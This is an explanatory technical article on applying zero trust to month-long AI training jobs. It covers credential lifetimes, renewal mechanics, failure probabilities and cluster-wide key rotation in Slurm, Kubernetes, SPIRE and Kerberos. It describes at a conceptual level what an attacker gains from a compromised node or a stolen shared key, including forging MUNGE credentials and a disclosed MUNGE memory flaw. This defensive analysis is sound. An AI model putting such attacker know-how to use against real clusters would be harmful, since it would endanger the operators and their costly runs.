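# Continuous verification and credential revocation in weeks-long AI training jobs

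## How a long training job runs, and what zero trust asks of it

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no user or machine gets access just because of its place on the network. Older designs relied on a firewall around the network, and anyone who got past it could reach most of what was inside. A zero trust system is designed on the assumption that an attacker is already inside. It checks access to each resource, repeats the check over time, and relies on short-lived credentials (data that prove an identity or a permission, such as tokens, certificates or tickets). John Kindervag coined the name while at the research firm Forrester. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference text. It defines the approach and lists seven tenets.

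Large AI training jobs are hard to reconcile with zero trust. A training job is one program spread over thousands of servers, which work in lockstep for weeks to adjust the weights, the numbers that make up the model. An operator normally authorizes the job once, at launch. The servers then exchange data over connections that nobody checks again, and the job periodically saves copies of the model, which remain long after it ends. If an attacker takes over a server on the third day, the check at launch won't detect it.

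The reference run is an invented example that shows the scale of a long training job. It uses 2,000 nodes (servers) with eight accelerators each (GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic), or 16,000 accelerators in all. It lasts 30 days and saves its state every 30 minutes. At 2 dollars per accelerator-hour, it costs 32,000 dollars an hour, or about 23 million dollars over 720 hours. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on a similar scale, using 16,384 GPUs for 54 days. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling training performance, reports 419 unexpected failures in that time, about one every three hours.

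### From submission to the last checkpoint

A scheduler assigns machines to training jobs. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) report in the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that Slurm is widely used on AI clusters built like supercomputers, and that Kubernetes is gaining ground in virtualized environments. Slurm's documentation is detailed enough to trace each check made when a job launches.

The first check happens at login, before Slurm is involved. In *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) describe how they built this stage for Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer with 5,448 GPUs. Researchers reach the login node through multi-factor authentication and a time-limited signed certificate. They also note that supercomputer designers typically secure the way in but, for the sake of speed, trust the interior instead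 of applying zero trust there.

The researcher then submits the job. According to the *Job Launch Design Guide* from SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, the user's numeric ID goes into a credential that later restricts who may run anything inside the job. Slurm's central controller checks that the user is allowed what the job requests, such as a particular cluster partition or job size, and then picks nodes or queues the request. To start the processes, the srun command requests a job step from the controller and receives another credential, which lists the allotted resources and is digitally signed by the controller. A background program on the first node validates the signature and forwards the request to its counterparts on the other nodes. Each checks that the job has not been cancelled since, then starts its ranks, which are the job's numbered processes, each usually driving one accelerator.

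The step credential has an expiry time, which matters at launch. SchedMD's support ticket *Job credential expired* (2022) describes a customer's tasks that failed to start with that error, and the suspected cause was that the machines' clocks disagreed. The launch sequence does not check the credential again once the ranks are running. The program on the node then waits for the tasks to finish or for the controller to order them to stop.

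Next, the ranks have to find each other. In PyTorch, a widely used training framework, each node contacts a meeting point, typically a key-value store, and joins the job's group using an id that the user made up, which is more a label than a password. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6, warns that the framework's distributed features have no authorization protocol, send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. Anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started the training. The maintainers cite performance as the reason and intend these features for internal networks only. The only protection at this stage is therefore the boundary of the fabric, the high-speed network that carries traffic between a job's nodes.

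The job then repeats the same training step. Every rank computes on its share of the data, the ranks add up their gradients (the directions in which the weights should move), and an optimizer updates the weights. Adding up the gradients is a collective operation, meaning communication in which all ranks of a group take part. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures, notes that one stalled rank idles every rank that depends on it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, reports that the libraries for these operations typically need the full list of members at the start and cannot change it afterwards. The steps therefore run over connections that the ranks opened at the beginning. Normal steps in the paper's tests took about 20 seconds, and at that pace the reference run would take some 130,000 steps.

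The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, the optimizer's state and the progress counters from which it can resume. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small incremental checkpoints in the memory of the node and its peers, and moves full ones to remote storage in the background. Only the copies bound for remote storage pass through a service that can require a credential, while those sent to peer memory just cross the fabric. An object store typically requires a credential at each request, but a parallel file system may do so only when a node first mounts it.

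| Moment in the job | What the operator's systems verify | Times in a reference run without failures |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The user's identity | Once |
| Submission | The user's identity and limits | Once |
| Launch of the ranks | The signature on the step credential; that the job still stands | Once |
| Ranks finding each other | The job's id, which is no secret | Once |
| Training steps | Nothing | None in about 130,000 steps |
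| Checkpoints to remote storage | A storage credential | From once per node to every one of 1,440 checkpoints |

Failures repeat part of the launch. On a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which would mean four or five a day for the reference run. In ordinary synchronous training, each interruption sends all ranks back to the last checkpoint and makes them reconnect, so a job that nominally passes its checks once may repeat some of them every few hours. How many checks it repeats depends on the type of restart. A cold restart gives all the machines back and requests them again, while a warm restart keeps the healthy machines and swaps in a standby.

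These restarts are unscheduled responses to hardware failures, and the accompanying health checks test for faulty chips, not intruders, so they shouldn't count as re-verification. Engineers are also trying to restart fewer machines. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and needed 10 minutes for a full restart, which left 44 percent of the time for training. Their method restarts only the group of machines that contains the fault while the others keep training, which raises the figure to 80 percent. As a result, nodes that appear healthy stay in the job longer without reconnecting.

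### What the NIST standard requires, and how often

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization decides what that party may do. A session is a period of communication based on one such decision, and re-authentication means proving identity again during the session. Rose and colleagues assign making the access decision and enforcing it to separate components. The policy decision point applies the organization's rules to grant, deny or revoke access. It sends its decision to a policy enforcement point, which sits between the requester and the resource and opens, monitors and eventually closes the connection.

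In a Slurm cluster, the controller acts roughly as the decision point and the program on each node as the enforcement point, but only at launch. There is no enforcement point between ranks. Rose and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to an airport, where everyone who has passed through security is trusted in the boarding area. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible. In the reference run, the zone includes 2,000 nodes and lasts 30 days.

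Three of the seven tenets bear on how long that may go on.

Under Tenet 3, an organization grants access to each resource per session. It first evaluates its trust in the requester, grants only the privileges that the task needs, and does not let access to one resource carry over to another. The explanation under the tenet allows the evaluation to have taken place only "sometime recently", rather than directly before the session or transaction.

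Tenet 5 concerns the machines themselves. The organization monitors and measures the integrity and security posture of every asset it owns, and trusts none of them inherently. If it discovers that an attacker has subverted an asset, it may treat that asset differently, up to refusing all its connections.

Tenet 6 makes authentication and authorization dynamic and requires constant reevaluation of trust during ongoing communication. It calls for continual monitoring but only "possible reauthentication and reauthorization", with triggers defined by the organization's own policy. Examples of triggers are elapsed time, a request for a new resource, a change to a resource and anomalous activity. The policy should balance security, availability, usability and cost-efficiency.

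The rest of the standard does not specify an interval either. Its definition of zero trust refers to per-request access decisions. Its abstract describes authentication and authorization as discrete functions that come before a session. Under its assumptions about networks, the evaluation of each asset should be "continual for as long as the session lasts". It is unclear what counts as a request or a session when 16,000 processes exchange data without pause. If the whole job is one session, a single check in 720 hours satisfies tenet 3. If each training step is a request, the definition requires a check every 20 seconds. An operator could choose almost any interval between the two and cite the text in support.

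The triggers in tenet 6 give less guidance than they seem to on when to re-check a training job. Once running, the job asks for few new resources and its traffic hardly varies, so re-checks are triggered mainly by elapsed time or by activity that monitoring flags as odd. The operator sets the time interval, and cost-efficiency weighs heavily in that choice. Rose and colleagues allow the decision point to put a session on hold while it re-authenticates the parties. In a collective operation, a hold on one rank holds up the entire job, which costs about 9 dollars a second in the reference run. If each re-check held the job up for one second, checking every hour would cost 6,400 dollars over the 30 days, and checking at every step would cost about 1.15 million. Nothing requires a re-check to stop the job, so the cost depends largely on whether the cluster can re-check while training continues.

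The vagueness probably does little harm in the setting the standard was written for. The standard was a response to remote workers, personal devices and cloud services, and NIST's June 2025 practice guide still describes the goal as access for a hybrid workforce and partners. A person's session ends when they finish work for the day, but a training job has no natural end before its last step.

Documents on AI clusters leave the same question open. For Isambard-AI, Alam and colleagues repeat the wording of tenet 6 almost unchanged, including most of the triggers and the balance. Guo and Tomlinson write more strongly that zero trust requires "strict and continuous authentication and authorization" for every user, device, application and workflow. In the same draft, they ask for workflows that continue through faults for weeks or months, and they warn that a single node failure can start a cascade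 that halts a multi-week run. Their passage on zero trust gives no interval for re-authentication either, though NIST covers the subject for supercomputers in separate guidance.

### A stolen credential and a compromised node

What a re-check is worth depends on what the attacker holds.

The first case is a stolen credential, where someone copies a token out of a log file or a node's memory and uses it from a different machine. Early expiry works well against this, since a thief can use a token with an hour left for only that hour, unless they can also renew it. Tying the credential to one device also helps, because the copy then fails elsewhere. Rose and colleagues lend some support to this approach when they say that a subject's credentials alone are insufficient to authenticate a device.

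A compromised node is a harder case, because the attacker controls a machine that belongs to the job and still has its valid credentials. Making the node authenticate again doesn't help, because its identity is genuine and it will receive a fresh credential. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has both the credentials and the company computer of a human resources employee may still get into the employee database. Zero trust should confine that attacker to what the employee could reach.

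Confining a node to its ordinary duties gives little protection in a training job, because those duties already affect the other nodes. Its gradients feed into weights that the other nodes use. According to PyTorch, it can also send work to other ranks, which will execute it without any check. Both of the mechanisms that SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* describes for traffic between hosts depend on a key that all the hosts share, and an attacker who reads it on one host can create credentials that the others accept. An accident at Meta gives some idea of what one machine can do to a model. Salpekar and colleagues traced a sudden jump of more than 10 million in 32 neighboring parameters, out of 2 trillion, to a single faulty host.

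The exposure window is the time from a compromise until the attacker's access has ended everywhere. If a thief steals a credential and cannot renew it, the window cannot outlast the credential. Credential lifetime does not limit the window for a compromised node. That window stays open until the operator gets evidence about the state of the machine itself and removes the machine, or until the job ends. In the reference run, an attacker who takes over a node at the end of day 3 and goes unnoticed has access for 27 days, during which the job writes 1,296 checkpoints.

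## Renewing tokens and certificates while the job runs

Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but they also force a 30-day job to replace its credentials many times without stopping. Renewal hardly affects the traffic between ranks, since frameworks like PyTorch don't authenticate it. The job needs credentials for services outside the fabric, for example to read training data, write checkpoints to remote storage or call the scheduler. If such a credential expires, the ranks keep training until one of them next contacts the service and the request fails.

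The loss from a failed checkpoint write depends on how the training code handles the error. If the code treats it as fatal, the job stops and loses the 30 minutes of work since the last checkpoint, worth 16,000 dollars in the reference run. If the code logs the error and carries on, the job trains without saving anything until a machine breaks. At 4.6 interruptions a day, the next one is on average 5.2 hours away, and repeating that much training costs about 167,000 dollars. A failed write on a single node can cause either loss, because each node usually writes its own part of the checkpoint and the rest is useless without it.

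### Which credentials expire, and when

| Credential | Default lifetime | Longest lifetime | Who renews it | What fails at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage session (AWS role) | 1 hour | 12 hours; 1 hour if one role's session opens another's | The cloud's own compute services and client library, or else the job's code | Reading data, writing checkpoints |
| Kubernetes service account token | 1 hour, but up to a year for automatically injected tokens | The operator's choice | The Kubernetes program on the node; the process must reread the file | Calls to the cluster's API server, requests for new cloud sessions |
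| SPIFFE workload certificate | 1 hour | The operator's choice, within the life of the signing certificate | An agent on the node | New encrypted connections to other services |
| Kerberos ticket | 1 day, not renewable | The lowest of four settings; vendors' examples allow 7 days of renewals | A helper program that the user or site runs beside the job | New access to Kerberos-protected file systems |
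| Slurm web token | 30 minutes | The requester's choice | Nobody; the user requests another | Commands sent to Slurm with that token |

On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a program gets temporary permissions by assuming a role, which is a named set of permissions. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* puts the length of such a session between 15 minutes and 12 hours. Each role also has its own limit, which is one hour by default according to AWS's *maxSessionDuration*, and an administrator has to raise it to allow longer sessions. A program that uses one role's session to assume a different role, which AWS calls role chaining, gets an hour at most, whatever the settings. A training job can easily run into this limit, for instance if the node has one role and the storage bucket accepts only another. Sessions that a user opens with permanent keys can last up to 36 hours according to AWS, or 5 percent of the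 reference run, but then somebody has to store a permanent key where the job can find it.

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, groups of containers placed together on one node. It gives each pod a signed token for a service account, which is an identity for programs rather than people. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, each token is tied to its pod and lasts one hour by default. In many clusters, though, the tokens last far longer. ManKier's *kube-apiserver*, a copy of the manual page for the cluster's central API server, lists an option, on by default, that extends automatically injected tokens to as much as a year, regardless of the cluster's own maximum. The option was meant to ease the move from an older kind of token that never expired. A sample token in Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* expires exactly 365 days after issue and has a "warnafter" field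 set to 3,607 seconds after issue.

The security company Tenable advises operators, in a configuration check for Kubernetes, to turn this extension off because it can keep a stolen token valid for a long time. The extension doesn't affect tokens that a pod requests explicitly, for example to use with a cloud provider. Those tokens have a minimum lifetime of ten minutes, according to the Kubernetes API text that MetaCPAN reproduces. The operator sets the maximum, and some platforms leave it very high. Red Hat's *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration* is a request to make the limit adjustable on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes, where it is 2^32 seconds, or about 136 years.

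SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity, which gives a program an identity based on where and how it runs instead of a stored password. SPIRE is the software that issues these identities. Vega, in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, credits much of the design to internal systems at Google, Facebook and Netflix. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for workload certificates, five minutes for web tokens and 24 hours for the server's signing certificate. An operator can set longer lifetimes for workload certificates, but they stop working when the signing certificate expires.

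Kerberos is an older system, common in universities and companies, in which a central server gives users tickets that prove their identity to other services. A ticket has two time limits, its lifetime and the period within which the user may keep renewing it. The manual page *KRB5.CONF(5)* lists client defaults of one day for the lifetime and zero for the renewal period. According to Oracle, each value is the minimum of four settings on the client and the server, so raising one of them often has no effect. In December 2023 an administrator told the Kerberos mailing list that his site had asked for 14-day tickets and kept getting one-day tickets. Hornstein (2023), in *Questions Regarding User Tokens*, replied first that the setting was in the wrong part of the configuration file.

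The example in MIT's *kdc.conf* uses a renewable period of seven days, and Red Hat's *Managing the Kerberos Domain* uses the same period with a 24-hour ticket. With those values, the reference run's ticket would expire at the end of day 7 unless someone logged in again. Notes from the University of Groningen show how to raise the renewable period from a week to a year, which would cover the whole run. The job would still have to renew the ticket every day, since Kerberos doesn't renew expired tickets.

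When a Slurm web token expires, a running job is unaffected unless a script inside it uses that token to contact the scheduler. According to SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*, Slurm accepts these tokens only for messages from a client to its controller and accounting database. Once the job is in the queue, Slurm uses its usual authentication, which relies on a key that all the hosts share.

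### One renewal, step by step

On a Slurm cluster that uses SPIRE, an agent runs on every node and a central server issues credentials. Before an agent can get credentials for the training processes, it must prove to the server which machine it is running on. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists several kinds of proof, such as a signed document from the cloud provider that describes the instance, a certificate tied to the machine's TPM (a security chip), or a join token that the server generated beforehand. The server then gives the agent its own certificate, which by default also lasts an hour.

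The agent presents this certificate to fetch its registration entries, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes. These are rules an administrator writes to link an identity to the properties a process must have. For example, an entry might specify that processes in a certain Slurm job count as the trainer. The server sends the agent only the entries that apply to it. The agent repeats this policy check every five seconds by default. If an administrator removes an entry, the agent no longer has a basis for renewing that identity.

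Halfway through a certificate's lifetime (after 30 minutes with the default settings), the agent sends the server a new signing request. The server signs it, and the agent caches the new certificate.

The training process collects its certificate from the agent over a local socket on the node, without a password. The agent looks up the calling process's ID, finds its properties (a plugin supplies the Slurm job information) and compares them with the entries. If the process keeps the socket open, the agent sends it each new certificate when it becomes available, so the process doesn't need to track expiry times.

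Finally, the client library has to use the new certificate for the next connection it opens. Existing connections stay open, because the two sides checked each other's certificates only when they connected.

Cloud storage adds an exchange. Deochake, Murphy and Gearheart (2025), in *A Multi-Cloud Framework for Zero-Trust Workload Authentication*, describe how this works from Kubernetes, an arrangement known as workload identity federation:

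1. The process obtains a token from its own cluster, marked as valid only for the cloud's token service.
2. It sends the token to that service.
3. The service checks the signature and compares the identity in the token with a policy that an administrator set up once.
4. It returns a temporary credential of the cloud's own kind.
5. The process uses that credential to reach the storage.

The security company SentinelOne used this method to replace permanent keys across more than 100 Kubernetes clusters. Such environments often have thousands of these keys. Deochake and colleagues report that the average credential lifetime afterwards was under 60 minutes.

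Lifetimes add up along such a chain, however. A thief who steals a one-hour Kubernetes token and exchanges it just before it expires gets a new cloud session, which can last 12 hours if the role allows it. The thief can then have access for up to 13 hours after the theft.

### Who does the renewing

SPIRE delivers a new certificate to the process, while Kubernetes writes a new token to a file that the application must reread. The kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each node, requests the new token when the old one is past 80 percent of its life or more than 24 hours old. The Kubernetes documentation suggests rereading the file on a schedule, such as every five minutes. With a one-hour token, the file is updated after 48 minutes and the process picks up the new token by minute 53, seven minutes before the old one expires.

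Some programs never reread the file. Alibaba Cloud warns that old versions of client-go, the library Go programs use to access Kubernetes, load the token once and keep it until it expires. While Kubernetes extends token lifetimes to a year, a 30-day training job with this fault can finish without anyone noticing. If the operator then follows Tenable's advice and turns the extension off, the same job loses access after an hour. The advice is sound, but an operator should test for such programs before following it, and not during a run.

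In the cloud, the client library handles much of the renewal. AWS's compute services supply temporary credentials and update them automatically, and the library fetches the new ones when it needs them. AWS's Python library starts trying about 15 minutes before expiry. This works as long as the job uses the role that comes with the machine. If an operator wants to narrow the job's permissions with a session policy, in line with zero trust, the job has to assume the role again itself. Its own code then has to renew that session, because the automatic update doesn't cover it.

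Computing centers faced the same problem long before zero trust was common, and those using Kerberos usually ran a small program beside the job. One, krenew, renews an existing ticket until its renewable period runs out. Another, k5start, can log in again at any time because it reads the user's long-term key from a file called a keytab. This removes the seven-day limit, but anyone who breaks into the node can copy the key and use it elsewhere, long after the job has finished.

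Hadoop, a system for processing data on large clusters, faced a problem closer to that of a training job, because thousands of tasks would have contacted the Kerberos server at once if each had logged in separately. Instead, the user logs in once, and the storage service issues a delegation token that all the tasks use. The cluster's resource manager renews the token, by default every day for at most seven days. At one renewal a day, a 30-day job would need about 30 renewals, compared with millions for hourly credentials on every node, but every task would hold the same token.

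HTCondor, a batch system popular in physics, keeps the long-lived credential off the nodes that run jobs. A program called a credential monitor stores it on the machine from which the user submits jobs and uses it to obtain short-lived tokens, which HTCondor copies to the node running the job. An attacker on that node finds only the current token and cannot make the next one, though HTCondor will keep delivering new ones as long as the job stays there. If some node in a cluster is likely to be compromised at some point, this seems better than putting a keytab on every node.

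### How renewals go wrong

An environment variable is a poor place for a credential that has to change. A process gets a copy of its environment when it starts, and other programs normally can't alter that copy afterwards, so a token placed there at launch stays the same until the process ends, even if a newer one is available in a file. AWS's libraries also check the environment before requesting the machine's role credentials. If a researcher exports a session token for a test and then launches the job from the same shell, the job may use that token and fail after an hour, even though automatic renewal was available.

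Slurm also passes its web tokens in an environment variable, SLURM_JWT, which can cause problems even before the token expires. According to SchedMD, interactive jobs that use srun don't work for a client that has the variable set, and one of its examples clears the variable inside the job before calling srun.

Data loading creates more copies of the token. A training process usually starts several helper processes to read and prepare data, and they may inherit its storage client and current token. If that client can't renew the token itself, the helpers keep the old one even after the parent renews its own. In many training jobs the helpers restart with a fresh token after each pass over the data, but a large language model may go through its data only about once, so its helpers can live as long as the run. With eight helpers per rank, the reference run would have 128,000 of them. If each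 renewed its own one-hour credential every 30 minutes, the issuer would get 184 million requests in 30 days. This load is a good reason to have one agent per node renew the credential and supply it to the processes on request.

Expiry times are reliable only if the machines agree on the time. Kubernetes' sample token is valid from the moment it is issued, so a verifier whose clock is behind the issuer's would reject a new token unless it allowed for some error. Kerberos tolerates a difference of five minutes by default. A slow clock on the node also delays renewal. If it is 12 minutes behind, the kubelet requests a replacement for a one-hour token just as the old one expires. The Slurm tasks in the 2022 support ticket, which failed to start with an expired job credential, probably had the same kind of problem.

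Another failure happens when all the nodes start together. Their credentials are then the same age, and 2,000 renewal requests arrive within seconds of each other, every half hour for a month. A cold restart after a hardware failure synchronizes the renewals again. With default settings, one Kubernetes API server handles at most 600 requests at a time, so the rest queue or retry. A SPIRE server accepts 500 signing requests per second from each network address, which is enough if every node has its own address. If the nodes reach the server through a load balancer that hides their addresses, the whole cluster shares that limit, and 2,000 signatures take four seconds.

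The limit on proving a node's identity is much tighter, at one attempt per second per address. If 2,000 nodes share the same load balancer's address, they would need 33 minutes, and an hourly certificate has only 30 minutes left when it is due for renewal. All the nodes could need to prove their identity at once after a software update that restarts every agent, since agents that keep their key only in memory have to do so again after a restart. A SPIRE setting lets the server see the real addresses behind a load balancer. The more general remedy is to spread renewals at random. Over five minutes, 2,000 requests come to fewer than seven a second.

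Public accounts of failed training runs focus on hardware, and may well describe a failure caused by an expired token as a storage or software error. Spark, an older data-processing framework, provides a clearer example. Its early versions could not write to secured Hadoop storage for more than seven days because the delegation tokens reached their maximum age. The developers later let running jobs log in again from a keytab. Seven days was enough for most data-processing jobs, so the limit mainly affected the few that ran continuously. A training job that runs for several weeks would exceed such a limit too.

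### How many renewals can fail

Suppose each node in the reference run holds a one-hour credential and renews it every 30 minutes, halfway through its lifetime. Over 30 days, that is 1,440 renewals per node, or 2.88 million across the 2,000 nodes. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that none fails is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^2,880,000 ≈ e^−2.88, or about 6 percent. Without retries, even a job with a very reliable issuer would therefore have about a 94 percent chance of at least one failed renewal during the month.

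With one retry, both attempts fail once in 10¹² renewals, so about one run in 350,000 would have a node that fails twice in a row. SPIRE's agent has time for about 15 retries in the 30 minutes before the certificate expires. It waits five seconds after the first failed contact with the server and increases the wait by half after each further failure, up to four minutes.

Real failures are rarely independent, though. When the issuer is down, all 15 retries fail on all 2,000 nodes, and the nodes can only keep using the credentials they have until those expire. If a credential lives for a time T and the node renews it after a fraction f of that time, a node that was just about to renew when the issuer went down has (1 − f)T left, which is the longest outage that every node is certain to survive. Nodes that have just renewed can last for the full T. If the renewals are evenly spread and the outage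 lasts for a time D between (1 − f)T and T, the share of nodes whose credentials expire is (D − (1 − f)T) / (fT). With hourly credentials renewed after 30 minutes, a 45-minute outage would leave half of the nodes without a valid one. For a training job, the first expiry matters far more than the average one, because one missing part spoils a checkpoint.

| Credential | Renewals on 2,000 nodes in 30 days | Chance that every first attempt succeeds | Outage that all nodes survive |
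|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour SPIFFE certificate, renewed at half-life | 2.88 million | 6% | 30 minutes |
| 1-hour Kubernetes token, renewed at 80% | 1.8 million | 17% | 12 minutes |
| 36-hour SPIFFE certificate, renewed after 12 hours | 120,000 | 89% | 24 hours |

The third row uses SPIRE's availability target, which controls how much certificate lifetime the agent keeps in reserve. The target must be at least 24 hours, and the certificate's lifetime must be at least 12 hours longer than the target. Otherwise, the agent goes back to renewing halfway through the certificate's lifetime. The operator would also have to extend the server's signing certificate beyond its 24-hour lifetime, because the workload certificates need 36 hours. A thief could use a stolen certificate and its key for up to 36 hours.

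In practice, the margins are slightly smaller than the formula gives. An agent that fails to reach the server may wait four minutes before retrying, so a 30-minute margin covers an outage of about 26 minutes. In Kubernetes, if a process rereads its token file only every five minutes, the 12-minute margin shrinks to about seven.

Extra issuers also help. SPIRE's agents spread their requests over all the server addresses they can find, and AWS lets clients switch to its token service in another region if the usual one is unreachable. But the job has to be able to switch, and a program that builds its own requests to AWS has to redirect them itself.

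An outage that lasts longer than the margin can require recovery work after it ends. The SPIRE agent's own certificate will have expired as well, so the agent has to prove the node's identity again. After a long enough outage, the agent's copy of the certificates it trusts may also be out of date, leaving it unable to verify the server. By default, SPIRE doesn't repair this, so someone has to recover the agent by hand. On 2,000 nodes, that could well take longer than the outage.

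### A compromised node renews too

The proofs of identity that SPIRE accepts remain valid after an attacker takes over a node's operating system. A signed document from the cloud provider still identifies the instance, and a certificate in a TPM still identifies the hardware. The attacker also gains control of the SPIRE agent, its key and everything in its cache. The agent relies on the operating system to identify the process calling it, so the attacker can pass off any process as the trainer.

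Kubernetes limits the damage somewhat. *KEP-1205*, the proposal that introduced the expiring tokens, lets a node use its own credentials to request tokens, but each token must belong to a pod running on that node. An attacker on one node therefore can't get tokens for pods elsewhere in the cluster. This helps little in a training job, because the pods on all the nodes usually run under the same service account, so any pod's token gives access to the same training data and checkpoint storage.

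In the reference run, an attacker who takes over a node at the end of day 3 can renew an hourly credential every 30 minutes, for a total of 1,296 renewals before the job ends. Each request looks just like those from the other 1,999 nodes. Retries, spare issuers and long reserves supply credentials to the attacker as reliably as to the job, until the issuer has a reason to refuse that node.

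## Replacing cluster-wide keys without stopping jobs

An issuer signs credentials with its own key, which can stay in use for months or years. Some of these keys exist only on a central server, but others are on every node because the software uses the same secret to create and check credentials. A training job that renews its tokens every half hour may therefore depend for 30 days on a key file that nobody has changed since the cluster was built.

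| Key | Where it is | What its holder can do | Default lifetime of what it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUNGE key | All Slurm hosts | Make Slurm credentials for any user | Typically 5 minutes |
| Key file of Slurm's own plugin | All Slurm hosts | Make Slurm credentials for any user | 1 minute for messages, 2 minutes for starting a job step |
| Slurm's web token key | Controller and accounting database | Make web tokens for any user | 30 minutes |
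| Private key of a certificate authority | The issuer | Make certificates that every program trusting the authority accepts | 1 hour with SPIRE |
| InfiniBand partition key | Every node in the partition | Exchange traffic with the partition | No expiry |
| InfiniBand management key | The fabric's manager and each network port | Change the settings of ports | No expiry |

Slurm uses MUNGE, an authentication service from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, by default. Slurm has also had its own authentication plugin since version 23.11. The Slurm credential lifetimes come from ManKier's copy of the *slurm.conf* manual page, which covers Slurm's main configuration file.

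### What a shared key gives an attacker

ManKier's *munged* manual page describes how the MUNGE daemon, which runs on every host, makes and checks credentials. When a program asks for a credential, the daemon records the program's user and group IDs and the current time, uses the key to compute a code that exposes any later change, and encrypts the result. The daemon on the receiving host verifies the code and rejects the credential if it has expired or if that host has already decoded it.

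The short lifetime limits someone who steals only a credential. Each host records only the credentials it has decoded itself, so a thief in the reference run could use a stolen one once on each of the other 1,999 nodes, but only for about five minutes. Someone who steals the key has no such limit, because they can keep making new credentials with the current time and any user ID, including root's.

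A shared key also makes it impossible to revoke a single node. Credentials from different nodes differ only in details that anyone with the key can set freely, including the origin address, which MUNGE takes from a setting of the daemon that creates the credential. Blocking the compromised node's address doesn't help, since the attacker can copy the key to another machine. To end the attacker's access, the operator has to replace the key on all 2,000 hosts.

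An attacker with an ordinary account on a login node could also have obtained the key, without controlling the node. *CVE-2026-25506* (Dunlap, February 2026) disclosed a flaw in every MUNGE version from 0.5 to 0.5.17. A local user could send the daemon a message with an oversized address length field, corrupt the daemon's memory and extract the part of the key that protects credentials from forgery. Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, knew of no attacks that used the flaw. EGI's *CRITICAL Risk MUNGE buffer overflow vulnerability* (2026), an advisory for a federation of research computing centers, later reported that a working demonstration existed and gave sites until April 1 to patch or risk suspension.

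Stronger login checks don't remove this dependence. A site can put a proxy in front of Slurm that authenticates users by any method it chooses and then submits their requests. According to SchedMD, the proxy's tokens are not passed to the job, which relies on MUNGE or Slurm's plugin once it is in the system. A researcher may log in with a hardware key and a ten-minute token, but a month-long job will still depend on the shared key until it ends.

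The web token key is less exposed, because compute nodes don't need it. SchedMD equates the power to create web tokens with "the power of root on a cluster", and the Slurm manual advises keeping the key off all machines except the controller and the database host. But AWS's managed Slurm service, PCS, uses one cluster secret both to authenticate compute nodes and to sign web tokens, so an attacker who extracts that secret from a node could also forge tokens for Slurm's web interface.

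### Rotation with an overlap

If an operator simply swapped the key on one node after another, nodes with the new key and nodes with the old one would reject each other's credentials until the last swap. The usual remedy is to let every host accept both keys for a while:

1. Copy the new key to every host, for checking credentials only. All hosts still sign with the old key.
2. When the last host has the new key, tell the hosts to start signing with it. They continue to accept the old one.
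3. Wait until every credential signed with the old key has expired.
4. Remove the old key from every host.

A host that signs with the new key before step 1 is complete will produce credentials that some others can't check. An operator who removes the old key too early makes hosts reject valid credentials. How long the old key has to stay depends on three times. Let D be the time that a change takes to reach all hosts, L the longest lifetime of any credential made with the old key, and S the largest difference between two hosts' clocks. The last host to switch may sign with the old key until D after step 2 begins. That credential is valid for another L, and a host with a slow clock will consider it valid for up to S longer. Counting from the start of step 2, the old key must therefore remain accepted for at least

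D + L + S.

Suppose the operator of the reference run uses Slurm's own plugin and a tool that updates 50 nodes at a time, taking 15 seconds per batch. The 2,000 nodes need 40 batches, so D is 10 minutes. L is 2 minutes, the default for a job step credential, and S is 1 minute. Step 1 takes 10 minutes. The old key must then stay for 13 more minutes, so removal can start at minute 23 and finish at minute 33.

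Distribution takes most of that time because the credentials are so short-lived. For other keys, most of the wait is the lifetime of the credentials. The waits below use the same values of D and S.

| Credentials made with the key | Longest lifetime (L) | Old key must stay accepted for |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm's own plugin | 2 minutes | 13 minutes |
| MUNGE, if it could hold two keys | 1 hour | 71 minutes |
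| SPIFFE certificates, default lifetime | 1 hour | 71 minutes |
| SPIFFE certificates with a long reserve | 36 hours | 36 hours 11 minutes |
| Kubernetes tokens with the automatic extension | 1 year | 1 year |

MUNGE's figure is an hour because a program may request a credential lifetime that long, though the default is five minutes. An operator can lower the maximum, but then has to keep the clocks more closely synchronized.

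Kubernetes operators can often drop the old key well before the year is up. The API server can check tokens against several keys while signing with one, and the kubelet renews each pod's token at least daily. If an operator drops the old key after two days, only programs that never reread their token file lose access, though a training job may contain such a program.

D is also harder to determine than the example suggests. A node that is out for repair during the rotation comes back with only the old key and can't rejoin. The reference run loses a machine every few hours, so a few nodes are probably out of service at any given time. The operator has to give these nodes the new key before returning them to the cluster.

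### What happens to running jobs in Slurm

MUNGE can't accept an old key and a new key at the same time. The daemon's manual page lists no command for loading a new key while it runs, and SIGHUP, which makes many daemons reload their configuration, only updates MUNGE's group memberships. An operator has to replace the key file and restart the daemon on every host. A request for key rotation was still open in November 2025, more than ten years after it was filed.

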